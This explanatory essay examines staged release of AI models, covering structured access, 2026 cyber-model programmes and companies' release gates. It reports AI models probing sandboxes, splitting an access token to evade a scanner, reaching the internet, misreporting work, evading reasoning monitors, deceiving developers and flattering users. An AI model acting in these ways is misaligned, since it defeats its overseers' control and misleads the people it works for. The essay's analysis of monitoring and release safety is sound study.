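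Withholding the last version of GPT-2 protected the public less as the months passed. The earlier steps produced useful research but didn't establish that staging prevented misuse. OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse in those nine months, but that could be because the delay worked, because GPT-2 was never very dangerous, or because misuse went undetected.

### From published copies to online services

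After publishing one size of GPT-2, OpenAI could withhold the next but could not take back the one it had published. It could withdraw access to its next model, GPT-3, because the model stayed on machines under its control and customers sent requests to it over the internet. OpenAI opened this service in June 2020 with a waiting list, which it dropped in November 2021.

Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, called this kind of arrangement "structured access" in a 2022 paper. The developer lets people use a model without handing it over. It restricts what they can do and has to stop them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or copying the model. It can also record requests, quickly strengthen a safeguard or close an account.

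A developer that offers a model as an online service can stage its release without making smaller versions. It can offer the same model to a thousand people and then to a million, or to both groups at once on different terms. The term "staged release" therefore became vaguer. For GPT-2 it meant publishing weaker versions before the full one, but for an online model it can mean almost any limited release that the developer intends to expand.

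In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman, who had led the GPT-2 report, sets out a scale of six levels of release: fully closed, staged access, a hosted model, access through an API, a downloadable model and fully open. She notes that there is no standard interval between stages, and that serious research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

Developers can also lose control of a model they host online. In 2022 Stability AI hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them 12 days after the hosted release. A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing the model, by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was seeing groups try this with its models, CNA reported.

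### What a developer can stage

A developer can limit the early users of a model in several ways and relax each limit separately.

A developer can choose who gets early access to a model. A random sample of customers gives the best forecast of how all customers will fare, but vetted professionals are less likely to misuse the model. The developer can also choose users to suit its own interests. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board pick the early users, so that outside auditors would not fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

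Developers can hold back some capabilities and tools when they release a model. A model that only writes text can do less than one that can also browse the web and run programs. Developers can also withhold fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's own examples. Middlebury researchers used fine-tuning to make GPT-2 write propaganda, and it can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

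A developer can cap how much people use the model. If 1,000 early users may each send 50 requests a day, the first week brings at most 350,000 requests. That is slightly more than the 300,000 needed for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses, so a capped stage can still reveal rare faults. Caps also slow attackers. Someone who sends 20 harmful requests to a model whose classifier catches 95% of them has a 64% chance of at least one success. If the developer closes the account at the fifth request its classifier flags, the chance falls to 23%. Because an attacker can open another account, the cap works better when the developer checks who its customers are.

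It can start with stronger safeguards than it expects to need and loosen them later, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology classifier.

A laboratory can also publish a model's weights or keep them private. Publishing the weights removes most of the other limits, because anyone with a copy can use the model as much as they like, fine-tune it and disable its safeguards.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

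In 2026 the largest developers staged their releases mainly because of concerns about computer security. A model that finds an unknown flaw in a program can help the program's maintainers repair it or help a criminal exploit it, and a maintainer's request may look the same as a criminal's.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. It gave access to the members of Project Glasswing, a programme to find and repair flaws in widely used software. Members included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. About 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, and it wanted defenders to repair as many as they could before models with similar abilities became common. It did not plan to offer Mythos Preview to the public, and said it would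 try out new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first.

Two months later, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to vetted partners and the same model, with fallback classifiers, to the public as Fable 5. The public could use the new model for most work immediately, while access for dangerous subjects remained limited to the vetted partners. Anthropic used the two names again in November for Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2.

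If somebody finds a way past Fable's classifiers, that person has something close to Mythos 5, however carefully Anthropic vetted its partners.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI rates dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, whose highest level is Critical. In the framework's 2025 version, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In August 2026, OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might reach that level. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*, this finding and the Hugging Face break-in led to a two-week pause in one kind of training for models the company meant to deploy. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold.

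OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began giving selected organisations access two days later. In its launch announcement, it promised the model to paying ChatGPT users and programmers "over the coming days". That left little time to learn from the selected organisations, so protection again depended mostly on the safeguards. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks.

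Security professionals who need that help can apply to Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. In August, OpenAI split Daybreak into two tiers, Blue and Red, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* that the higher tier received a more advanced cybersecurity model. Red is for work such as penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to break into its systems, and for writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw.

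On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers and rated it Critical. According to CNA, all approved Red customers were to get it over the following weeks. The same day, OpenAI opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber, which it rated one level lower, to every Red customer, about 12 weeks after announcing it. OpenAI thus gives each new model to the smallest group while opening its predecessor to a larger one.

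OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says that the company trained the model to stay within the scope a researcher sets. The model did so in 99.93% of attempts on the ExploitGym Honeypot test, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*. In 10,000 attempts, which a busy customer could run in a short time, that would be seven violations instead of 551. Customers might see fewer because the test left out the safety instructions that OpenAI adds in real use, but the model may also have recognised the test. OpenAI also monitors the model continuously and limits the riskiest tools to approved internet addresses.

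### Gemini 4 Argon

Google opened its own restricted programme, Fairwind, on 2 September. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) describes it as a way for governments and trusted partners to use Google's cyber defence tools. It has more than 650 partners, and its first model was the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, according to Inc. Russia.

Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and said it would withhold the model from the public for now. Google planned to give access first to Fairwind's cyber defenders. They and Google's internal teams would get a version without safeguards against cyber misuse. Paying programmers and subscribers to Google's most expensive consumer plan would follow, but Google gave no date for them.

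According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026), Google said that it could release such capabilities safely only in phases, and that it was still adjusting the safeguards with early testers' feedback. Before the wider release, it was strengthening protection against cyberattacks and against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. It was also taking part in a voluntary US government scheme that gives officials access to models before release.

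| Release | First users | What the developer withheld | Time to wider access | Stated basis for wider access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Project Glasswing members and maintainers of important software | The whole model, from everyone else | No general release planned; Fable 5 followed after two months | New safeguards, tried first on a less dangerous model |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026 | Vetted partners for Mythos 5; any customer for Fable 5 | Help with risky subjects, from Fable 5 users | None for Fable 5 | Classifiers that divert risky requests |
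| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Selected organisations | Advanced cyber help, from the public | Days, as announced | A public version that refuses advanced cyber requests |
| GPT-6 Cyber, November 2026 | Selected Daybreak Red customers | The whole model, from everyone else | Weeks, as announced, and only to other Red customers | OpenAI's approval of each customer |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | Fairwind cyber defenders and Google's staff | The whole model, from the public | No date at launch | Stronger safeguards, adjusted with testers' feedback |

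### A head start is different from a trial

Glasswing, Daybreak and Fairwind serve mainly to give defenders a head start, and they are less useful than canary releases for finding faults. Their members are professionals vetted by the developer, so they rarely include the people the safeguards are meant to stop. Many members also use a model with fewer safeguards than the public version. A month without incidents among these users is therefore some evidence that the model stays within its limits when experts use it, but very little evidence of how well the public version's classifiers will resist attackers.

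The benefit of a head start depends on how fast people repair the flaws the model finds. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber had helped it write working exploits for 948 flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system, of which 588 were previously unknown. It also found 81 serious unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had begun to release repairs. If the maintainers of Linux repaired half of the remaining unknown flaws each month, a two-day head start would achieve almost nothing. A two-month head start would be useful, though 147 of the 588 flaws would still be open when it ended, and computers whose owners had not installed the repairs would remain exposed to all 588.

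Repairs can fall behind a schedule such as "the coming weeks", so a developer could instead tie wider access to the share of flaws that maintainers have repaired.

### Stages inside the company

AI laboratories usually use a model internally for some time before releasing it to customers. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described research, internal deployment and external deployment as three stages with different protections.

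OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes during research. The company rebuilt its research systems after the Hugging Face break-in showed that a sandbox alone could not reliably contain a capable model, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. It now trains its most advanced models in environments with no live internet connection. Each sandbox has limited permissions, and virtual machines and network barriers add further separation.

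OpenAI also built a system called Control Room, which can halt research models' output within 35 seconds of an order. It works on the computers that run the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team building its own shutdown control. Someone still has to give the order, and staff have up to 30 minutes to check a severe alert, so the check can take far longer than the shutdown.

Internal deployment begins when employees use the model in their own work. They may give it access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure. The model is no longer sandboxed, so OpenAI relies more on alignment (how far the model pursues what its developers intend), along with limits built into its systems and live monitoring. OpenAI monitors for attempts to get round security restrictions, take data out of the company or send sensitive information to an unauthorised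 destination.

External deployment exposes the model to people who may want to misuse it, and to so much use that even rare failures happen often. OpenAI describes its task at this stage as protecting against both misuse and misalignment.

The number of users grows at each stage, but the danger doesn't necessarily grow with it. An agent working for one of a few hundred employees may be able to change the company's own code, which a member of the public using a chatbot cannot do. In the rough formula $p \times n \times s$ for expected harm, internal deployment has a small $n$ and possibly a very large $s$. A company that counts only outside customers may treat its staff's use as harmless. Thousands of Google employees were already working with Argon when the public first heard of it.

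OpenAI now asks for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, and wants stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It says this will slow its releases. It has already stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, after a model in training got around its network isolation in September and reached the internet.

### Is staging superfluous?

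Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who has graded AI companies on their safety practices, doubts that staged release matters much for online models. He argued that most new models are only slightly better than those already available, so there is no large jump to divide into stages. A developer would also learn little from a narrow first release if its evaluations bring out a model's dangerous abilities, it leaves a margin in case they miss something, its safeguards resist attack, and it monitors for attempted misuse.

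Whether he is right depends on how often the other protections fail. Suppose evaluation, safeguards and monitoring each fail to stop one dangerous attempt in 100, independently of each other. About one attempt in a million then succeeds. If staging halves that number, it prevents an average of half a success per million attempts, which may not be worth making millions of people wait. If each protection instead fails one time in five, 8,000 attempts in a million succeed, and halving that number prevents 4,000.

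Stein-Perlman did not think any company had reached the better of these two situations, and events in 2026 support his view. OpenAI missed signs of trouble for weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release tests had not revealed its models' worst behaviour. The failures may also not be independent.

He also limited the objection to models whose abilities were not yet close to dangerous, and wrote that staging would matter more once fairly small advances could enable catastrophic misuse. By OpenAI's own ratings, cybersecurity now looks close to that point, as the company's models went from High to Critical within a year. If a model can almost break into a power company's network, for example, a small improvement may let it succeed.

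He tentatively proposed releasing the most advanced models at first without fine-tuning and without powerful scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan, use tools and work for hours. Full access would go to trusted users, or to few enough untrusted users that the developer could watch each one closely. The 2026 programmes resemble the trusted-user option. A small, closely watched group of ordinary customers would add some evidence about public use that vetted partners can't provide, although the group might well include no attackers.

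Withholding scaffolding is hard because customers usually write their own. A developer can keep its best tools to itself, offer the model only through its own app, or limit how many requests a customer's program may send. But once it lets outside programs call the model freely, it loses most of its control over what people build around the model.

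## What did the AI stages catch, and what got past them?

Developers have caught some faults while only their own staff could use a model, others during a limited preview, and others only after hundreds of millions of people had access. Five cases have fairly detailed accounts, but most of the details come from the developers, who choose which faults to describe, so we can't tell from them what share of faults each stage catches.

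| Fault | Stage at which it came to light | Who noticed | People exposed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat became hostile or declared its love in long conversations, February 2023 | Limited preview | Journalists and other early users | More than a million within about two weeks | Microsoft capped the length of conversations |
| A GPT-4o update flattered users, April 2025 | General release | Users, and OpenAI staff who followed their feedback | Up to 500 million weekly users | OpenAI began a rollback on the fifth day |
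| A long-running OpenAI model got round its restrictions, 2026 | Internal deployment | OpenAI | Employees with limited access; OpenAI's account gives no number | OpenAI paused access, then restored some of it |
| An OpenAI model in training reached the internet, 20 September 2026 | Research | An automated monitor | No users, but the model contacted an outside chatbot | OpenAI stopped the run and paused similar work |
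| GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped its instructions and misreported its actions, September 2026 | Tests before release | OpenAI's safety team | No customers | OpenAI cancelled the release |

### The long-running model inside OpenAI

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods and gave some employees access to it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model then misbehaved in ways that the tests before deployment had not shown. When a restriction blocked it, the model often kept looking for a way around, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user.

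In one internal test, the model had to find a way to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, a task taken from a public contest. Staff told the model to post its results only on Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The sandbox blocked outside access, so the model searched for an hour until it found a weakness, then uploaded its work.

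In another case, the model noticed that other systems had already submitted private solutions to its problem, and it tried to fetch them from the grading system. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it detected an access token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them only when its program ran, so the scanner never processed the whole token. The model wrote openly that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

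Many safety controls for AI assistants check one action at a time. Storing half a token looks harmless, and so does joining two strings of text, so these controls may approve every step of a theft. OpenAI therefore paused access and built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session and alert the user. It also turned the observed failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. It then restored limited access, and by 20 July it had observed no serious evasion in the several weeks since.

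Limiting the number of users did not keep the effects inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record-setting submissions cited it, including one produced by Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The model had leaked a useful training method, but closing the submission would have been too late if it had leaked a password instead.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more bad actions than the old ones had, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. But a replay like this can make a new safeguard look better than it is. Suppose the old safeguards caught half of all bad actions at random, and staff replayed only the cases they missed. The old safeguards would have caught none of those cases the first time,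 but would catch about half if run again. OpenAI doesn't report running the old safeguards again. One of the misses it judged to be of low severity was a command to end every process the model was permitted to end on its machine, which did no damage because it timed out.

OpenAI published this account one day before it announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. The lesson from the long-running model would have been useful in that evaluation. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all its frontier evaluations and reinforcement learning runs.

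On 20 September, a model in training exploited a mistake in the setup of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and reached a public chatbot. The wider monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. But staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI built its Control Room to speed up this last step. OpenAI wrote in November that it also has teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out of its research systems.

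### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but its safety team found two problems. The model continued tasks without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools when this was unsafe. It also gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had done. The model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

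The model had improved in another respect, which OpenAI calls laziness. It was less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between the two. The long-running model had the same problem. An agent that tries another way after its first attempt fails will finish more tasks, but some of the obstacles it gets around are deliberate restrictions.

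*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that OpenAI would keep using the cancelled update's base model for later versions. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after the cancellation (Bloomberg, 2026).

GPT-6.2 still had part of the reporting problem. According to the system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. For example, an agent might fail to open 40 of 1,000 files and report the job as finished. GPT-6.2 may well be more honest than the cancelled GPT-6.1, since the quoted comparison is only with GPT-6. Still, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 partly because of poor reporting, then released a model that was worse in one aspect of reporting than the one already on sale.

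Tests before release also found that GPT-6.2 was easier to jailbreak, or talk out of its safeguards. OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses, but thezvi thinks this only partly fixed the problem.

Testing can stop a release only if the model misbehaves during the test. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. So the stage that caught GPT-6.1 may be less able to catch a similar fault in later models. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which relays interviews by Axios, reports that some unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic are more capable than anything on sale and harder to control in internal tests. Some of them may never be released to the public.

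### Bing Chat's long conversations

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft opened a chatbot in its search engine Bing to people from a waiting list. The chatbot ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Within about two weeks, more than a million people in 169 countries had access. Kevin Roose, a columnist at the *New York Times*, talked to it for two hours, and it declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Other users published answers in which it insulted or threatened them.

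After the first week, Microsoft said that in conversations of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or users could provoke it into a tone the company had not intended. A language model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, so once a conversation turns dramatic, a dramatic reply becomes more likely. That reply then becomes part of the text the model uses to produce the next one.

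On 17 February Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions and each user to 50 questions a day. It said most people found their answers within five questions and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. A few days later it raised the conversation limit to six questions, and then raised it further in steps. The cap was a crude fallback that also cut off harmless conversations, but it took effect quickly and Microsoft did not have to retrain the model.

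The preview exposed the fault before general release, but it involved far more people than necessary. Suppose that 1% of conversations are very long and that one in 20 of those goes badly. One conversation in 2,000 would then go badly, so by the rule of three, about 6,000 ordinary conversations would have a 95% chance of including a bad one. A preview with a few thousand people would have produced that many within days. Paid testers who asked five questions and stopped would never find the fault, no matter how many Microsoft hired.

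A small test had given some warning before the large preview began. In November 2022, a user of a previous test version complained on a Microsoft support forum that the chatbot was rude. One complaint among many is easy to overlook, and this one may have been about a slightly different model.

### How GPT-4o's flattery passed a live trial

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 went through several checks, including a trial with real users, before OpenAI released it to everyone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes to the model behind ChatGPT that had each looked beneficial alone. One change used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers as an extra reward in training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had held back sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to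 hear.

The new version did well in tests of mathematics, coding and conversation. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company then ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of people on the old one. The users who got the new version seemed to like it.

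OpenAI chose the numbers over its staff's vague doubts. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday, feedback had made it clear that the model was flattering people, endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

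The A/B test measured thumbs-up marks, preferences between pairs of answers, and how people used the product. People often enjoy flattery, so this fault could improve the results. A larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. If people prefer the flattering version in 54% of comparisons, its lead over an even split is about 2.5 times the standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) after 1,000 comparisons, and about 25 times after 100,000.

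The trial was also a poor second barrier because it used much the same signal as the training. If the training had taught the model to win approval at the expense of honesty, counting approvals could not reveal it. Some harm also comes after the feedback, as when someone whom ChatGPT encourages to quit a job clicks thumbs-up that evening and regrets the decision a year later. OpenAI concluded that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

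A better test wouldn't depend on whether the user is pleased. For example, testers could submit the same weak essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's. If the model gives the user's essay a higher mark, the difference measures the flattery. Such a test needs no live users, but testers have to anticipate the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and was researching related problems, but had not made any of this part of its release process.

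It is easy to say in hindsight that OpenAI should have listened to its expert testers. How much weight their doubts deserved depends on how often they have doubts about good updates. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. An uneasy reaction then means a fault in

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.8}{0.1\times 0.8+0.9\times 0.3}\approx 23\%$$

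of cases. That is too low to justify cancelling an update but high enough to justify a week of extra testing, since GPT-4o's users already had a working version.

The final rollout was also too fast to limit the damage. OpenAI went from the first users to all users in about a day, and needed roughly two more days to recognise the fault. If it had stopped at 5% of users over the weekend, at most about 25 million weekly users would have had the new version instead of 500 million. The fault would probably still have come to light, because 25 million people post many screenshots, and users who complained publicly described the flattery in words, while the earlier trial had collected mostly clicks.

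OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics look good, and to try some updates first with volunteers who give direct feedback. Volunteers can explain what bothers them, but they may be more enthusiastic and knowledgeable than the average user, and less likely to rely on the chatbot in a crisis.

### What the limited releases of 2026 revealed

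The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* appeared on the day the first customers got the model, so it could not include what they found. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged at the launch that a new model's behavior after release was still uncertain.

OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal programming tasks and found that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But on 28 September, AISI published simulations in which Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In these simulations, Jackson writes, the model invented identities to deceive software developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to public projects. Astra often appeared to know that it was in a simulation, but AISI's Robert Kirk said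 that it also attacked targets it had stated were real.

Both results can be right, because most programming tasks offer little reason or opportunity to attack anybody. A model can behave better than its predecessor on those tasks and still behave worse when an attack would help. A first stage of ordinary work would have the same blind spot as OpenAI's simulation. AISI's results also appeared 25 days after the release began, too late to influence the public debate about whether OpenAI should start it.

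Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public without first trying its new classifiers in a limited release. The reported safeguard bypass that led to US export controls came to light after the general release. Vetted partners might not have found it in a preview either.

Early access for defenders has produced some repairs, such as Mozilla's fixes for the Firefox flaws that OpenAI found with GPT-6 Cyber. These fixes show that the model can help defenders, but not that restricting it made Firefox safer. Showing that would require three dates for each flaw: when the model found it, when most users had installed the repair, and when an attacker first used it or could have found it with a publicly available model. If the second date came before the third for most flaws, the head start worked as intended.

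A limited release also has to stay limited. A developer could measure leaks by counting requests that come from outside approved organisations or through stolen accounts. A low count would be weak evidence that access has stayed limited, because someone using an approved customer's password looks like that customer.

### Why incident databases cannot answer the question

The AI Incident Database collects cases, mostly from news reports, in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Stanford's AI Index counted 149 incidents in it for 2023 and 233 for 2024, a rise of 56%. Nobody has a figure for total AI use comparable to Waymo's mileage, so we can't tell whether incidents per use rose or fell. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 100 million to 300 million between late 2023 and late 2024. If all AI use also tripled, incidents per use fell by almost half, but if it grew by only a quarter,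 they rose by a quarter.

The number of reports also depends on who is looking. According to KTVU's list of incidents, Google disclosed Gemini's May break-ins only in September 2026, after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked about them. Anthropic found its own only after OpenAI's disclosure. The list also includes an attempt to hack a Canadian government website, though the research lab Transluce could not confidently attribute the attempt to OpenAI's agents. A chart of these reports would rise steeply from July to September, partly because companies had started to search. It would also make developers who keep good records and publish their mistakes look more dangerous than those who do neither.

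Comparing staged with unstaged releases in such a database would be misleading, because developers stage the models they fear most. In an invented example, a company releases ten dangerous models in stages and ten low-risk ones all at once. Each dangerous model would have caused 20 incidents without staging, but causes ten with it. Each low-risk model causes two. The database would then contain 100 incidents from staged releases and 20 from the others, so staged releases would look five times as dangerous even though staging had prevented 100 incidents.

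Developers could publish better records, stating for every release how many uses each stage had, which faults they found there, and which came to light later. If a company found 30 faults in internal use, six in the preview and four after general release, the preview caught six of the ten known faults that internal use had missed. The figure would still leave out faults that nobody has found. It also wouldn't show how many of the six the company would have caught without a preview, a day after general release and before they harmed many people.

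### What a controlled comparison would take

None of the tests that OpenAI describes compares releases that went through stages with similar releases that did not. The A/B test of GPT-4o compared two versions of a model, and the simulation of 54,000 tasks compared two models. OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident tested a monitor on a known case, and the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, according to Business Today.

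Varying the length of the first stage at random, which would be practical for cloud software, is hard for AI models because developers release so few of them. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year before the faulty one came to light. Suppose that a fifth of major updates cause a serious incident after a short stage, and that a long stage halves this to a tenth. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance, a study needs about

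$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.2\times0.8+0.1\times0.9)}{(0.2-0.1)^2}\approx 196$$

updates in each group, or nearly 400 in all. At five a year, that would take almost 80 years.

Smaller changes, such as edits to a chatbot's standing instructions or a classifier's threshold, happen more often, but each is probably less likely to cause a serious incident. If 1% cause one after a short stage and 0.5% after a long stage, the study would need about 9,300 changes. Microsoft's Azure, with more than 300 rollouts a day, makes that many in a month. An AI developer would need longer, but several developers could pool their results. They would learn whether longer stages make small changes safer, but the finding might not hold for new models, which worry people most and can fail in ways that an edited instruction can't.

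## Who decides that a system may move to the next stage?

No experiment has yet shown how long each stage of an AI release should last, so someone has to decide on weaker evidence whether a system is ready for more users. A stage gate is the written condition that the system must meet before it moves to the next stage. Suppose a hospital runs an X-ray program in shadow mode. The hospital might start showing doctors the program's advice once the program has found at least 90% of the fractures in 1,000 consecutive cases. The head of radiology can still refuse the move. If the share then falls below 85% in any month, the program goes back to shadow mode.

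This gate has a measure, a threshold, a person who can refuse, and a rule for going back. The hospital should set the threshold before it has any results, as in the FDA's change control plans. It also has to limit the number of attempts. If a program that ought to fail has a 10% chance of passing by luck, and its maker may enter five versions, there is a 41% chance that at least one passes. The person who can refuse should not depend on the release going ahead. The threshold for going back is a little lower than the one for going forward, so that chance variation around 90% doesn't switch the program on and off every month.

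### The gates at three companies

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the published policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the thresholds in those policies describe in words what a model would have to be able to do.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, April 2026 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help | No threshold | Gives enough help with major attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
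| Biological and chemical weapons | High: helps novices make known weapons. Critical: helps an expert create a dangerous new one, or does all the work itself | One threshold for known weapons and one for new ones | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| AI research | High: is worth as much as a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: automates AI research fully | Doubles the rate of AI progress, plausibly through automation | "Substantially" accelerates AI progress |

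The last row has the clearest numbers. One sign of OpenAI's Critical level is producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anterola and colleagues show that this can be equivalent to Anthropic's doubling. A year at double speed brings 12 months of extra progress, and so do three months at five times the normal speed. On a combined score from many tests, Anthropic's Mythos Preview gained 16 points over Opus 4.5 in 134 days, about 2.7 times the company's earlier rate. That is well below five times, but the calculation covers only progress made before Mythos Preview could help with research.

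Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), preset scores on automated tests suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and the planned safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, who is also responsible for the company's sales, makes the final decision or designates someone else to make it, and either can decide without the group. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

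A model at the High level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that OpenAI did not state how much assurance this takes, and so had committed itself to little. One executive could read the phrase as a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster and another as one in a million. The rule for moving back a stage is also loose. OpenAI will review safeguards that it finds are not working as expected, but the framework sets no point at which it must withdraw a model.

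For its biological weapons gate, the April 2026 version of Anthropic's policy calls for a compelling case that the model does not significantly raise the likelihood of a catastrophe, and no longer lists in advance the tests that would decide this, according to Anterola and colleagues. Anthropic acknowledged that it was hard to be confident whether a model crosses the threshold for known weapons. It also wrote that many existing models already give the "significant help" described in its threshold for new weapons, if the wording is taken literally, and that it expected to revise that wording. This is candid, but it means the company interprets its threshold after seeing the results.

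Deciding whether a system may move to the next stage would still require judgement even if the threshold were a number. In one of Anthropic's trials, the measured benefit of Opus 4.5 to people writing laboratory protocols was a factor of 1.97, just under a preset warning level of 2. The trial was small and had no confidence interval, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 means very little.

In the 2025 versions of their policies, Anthropic left the final decision to its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, and Google DeepMind left it to an internal governance body. Neither company gave outsiders a veto.

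The policies only partly cover internal deployment. Before OpenAI uses a model with High cyber ability internally at large scale, it requires safeguards in case the model is misaligned. At the Critical level, it requires safeguards during development. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. Anthropic's threshold for AI research also mainly concerns work inside the company.

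### What the companies loosened and tightened

In April 2025 OpenAI dropped its promise not to release any model above "medium" risk and said it would consider releasing even a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). The framework allows such an adjustment only if OpenAI confirms what the rival did, acknowledges the adjustment publicly, judges that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keeps its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. This rule could still lower standards, because each developer would only have to stay slightly ahead of the least careful one.

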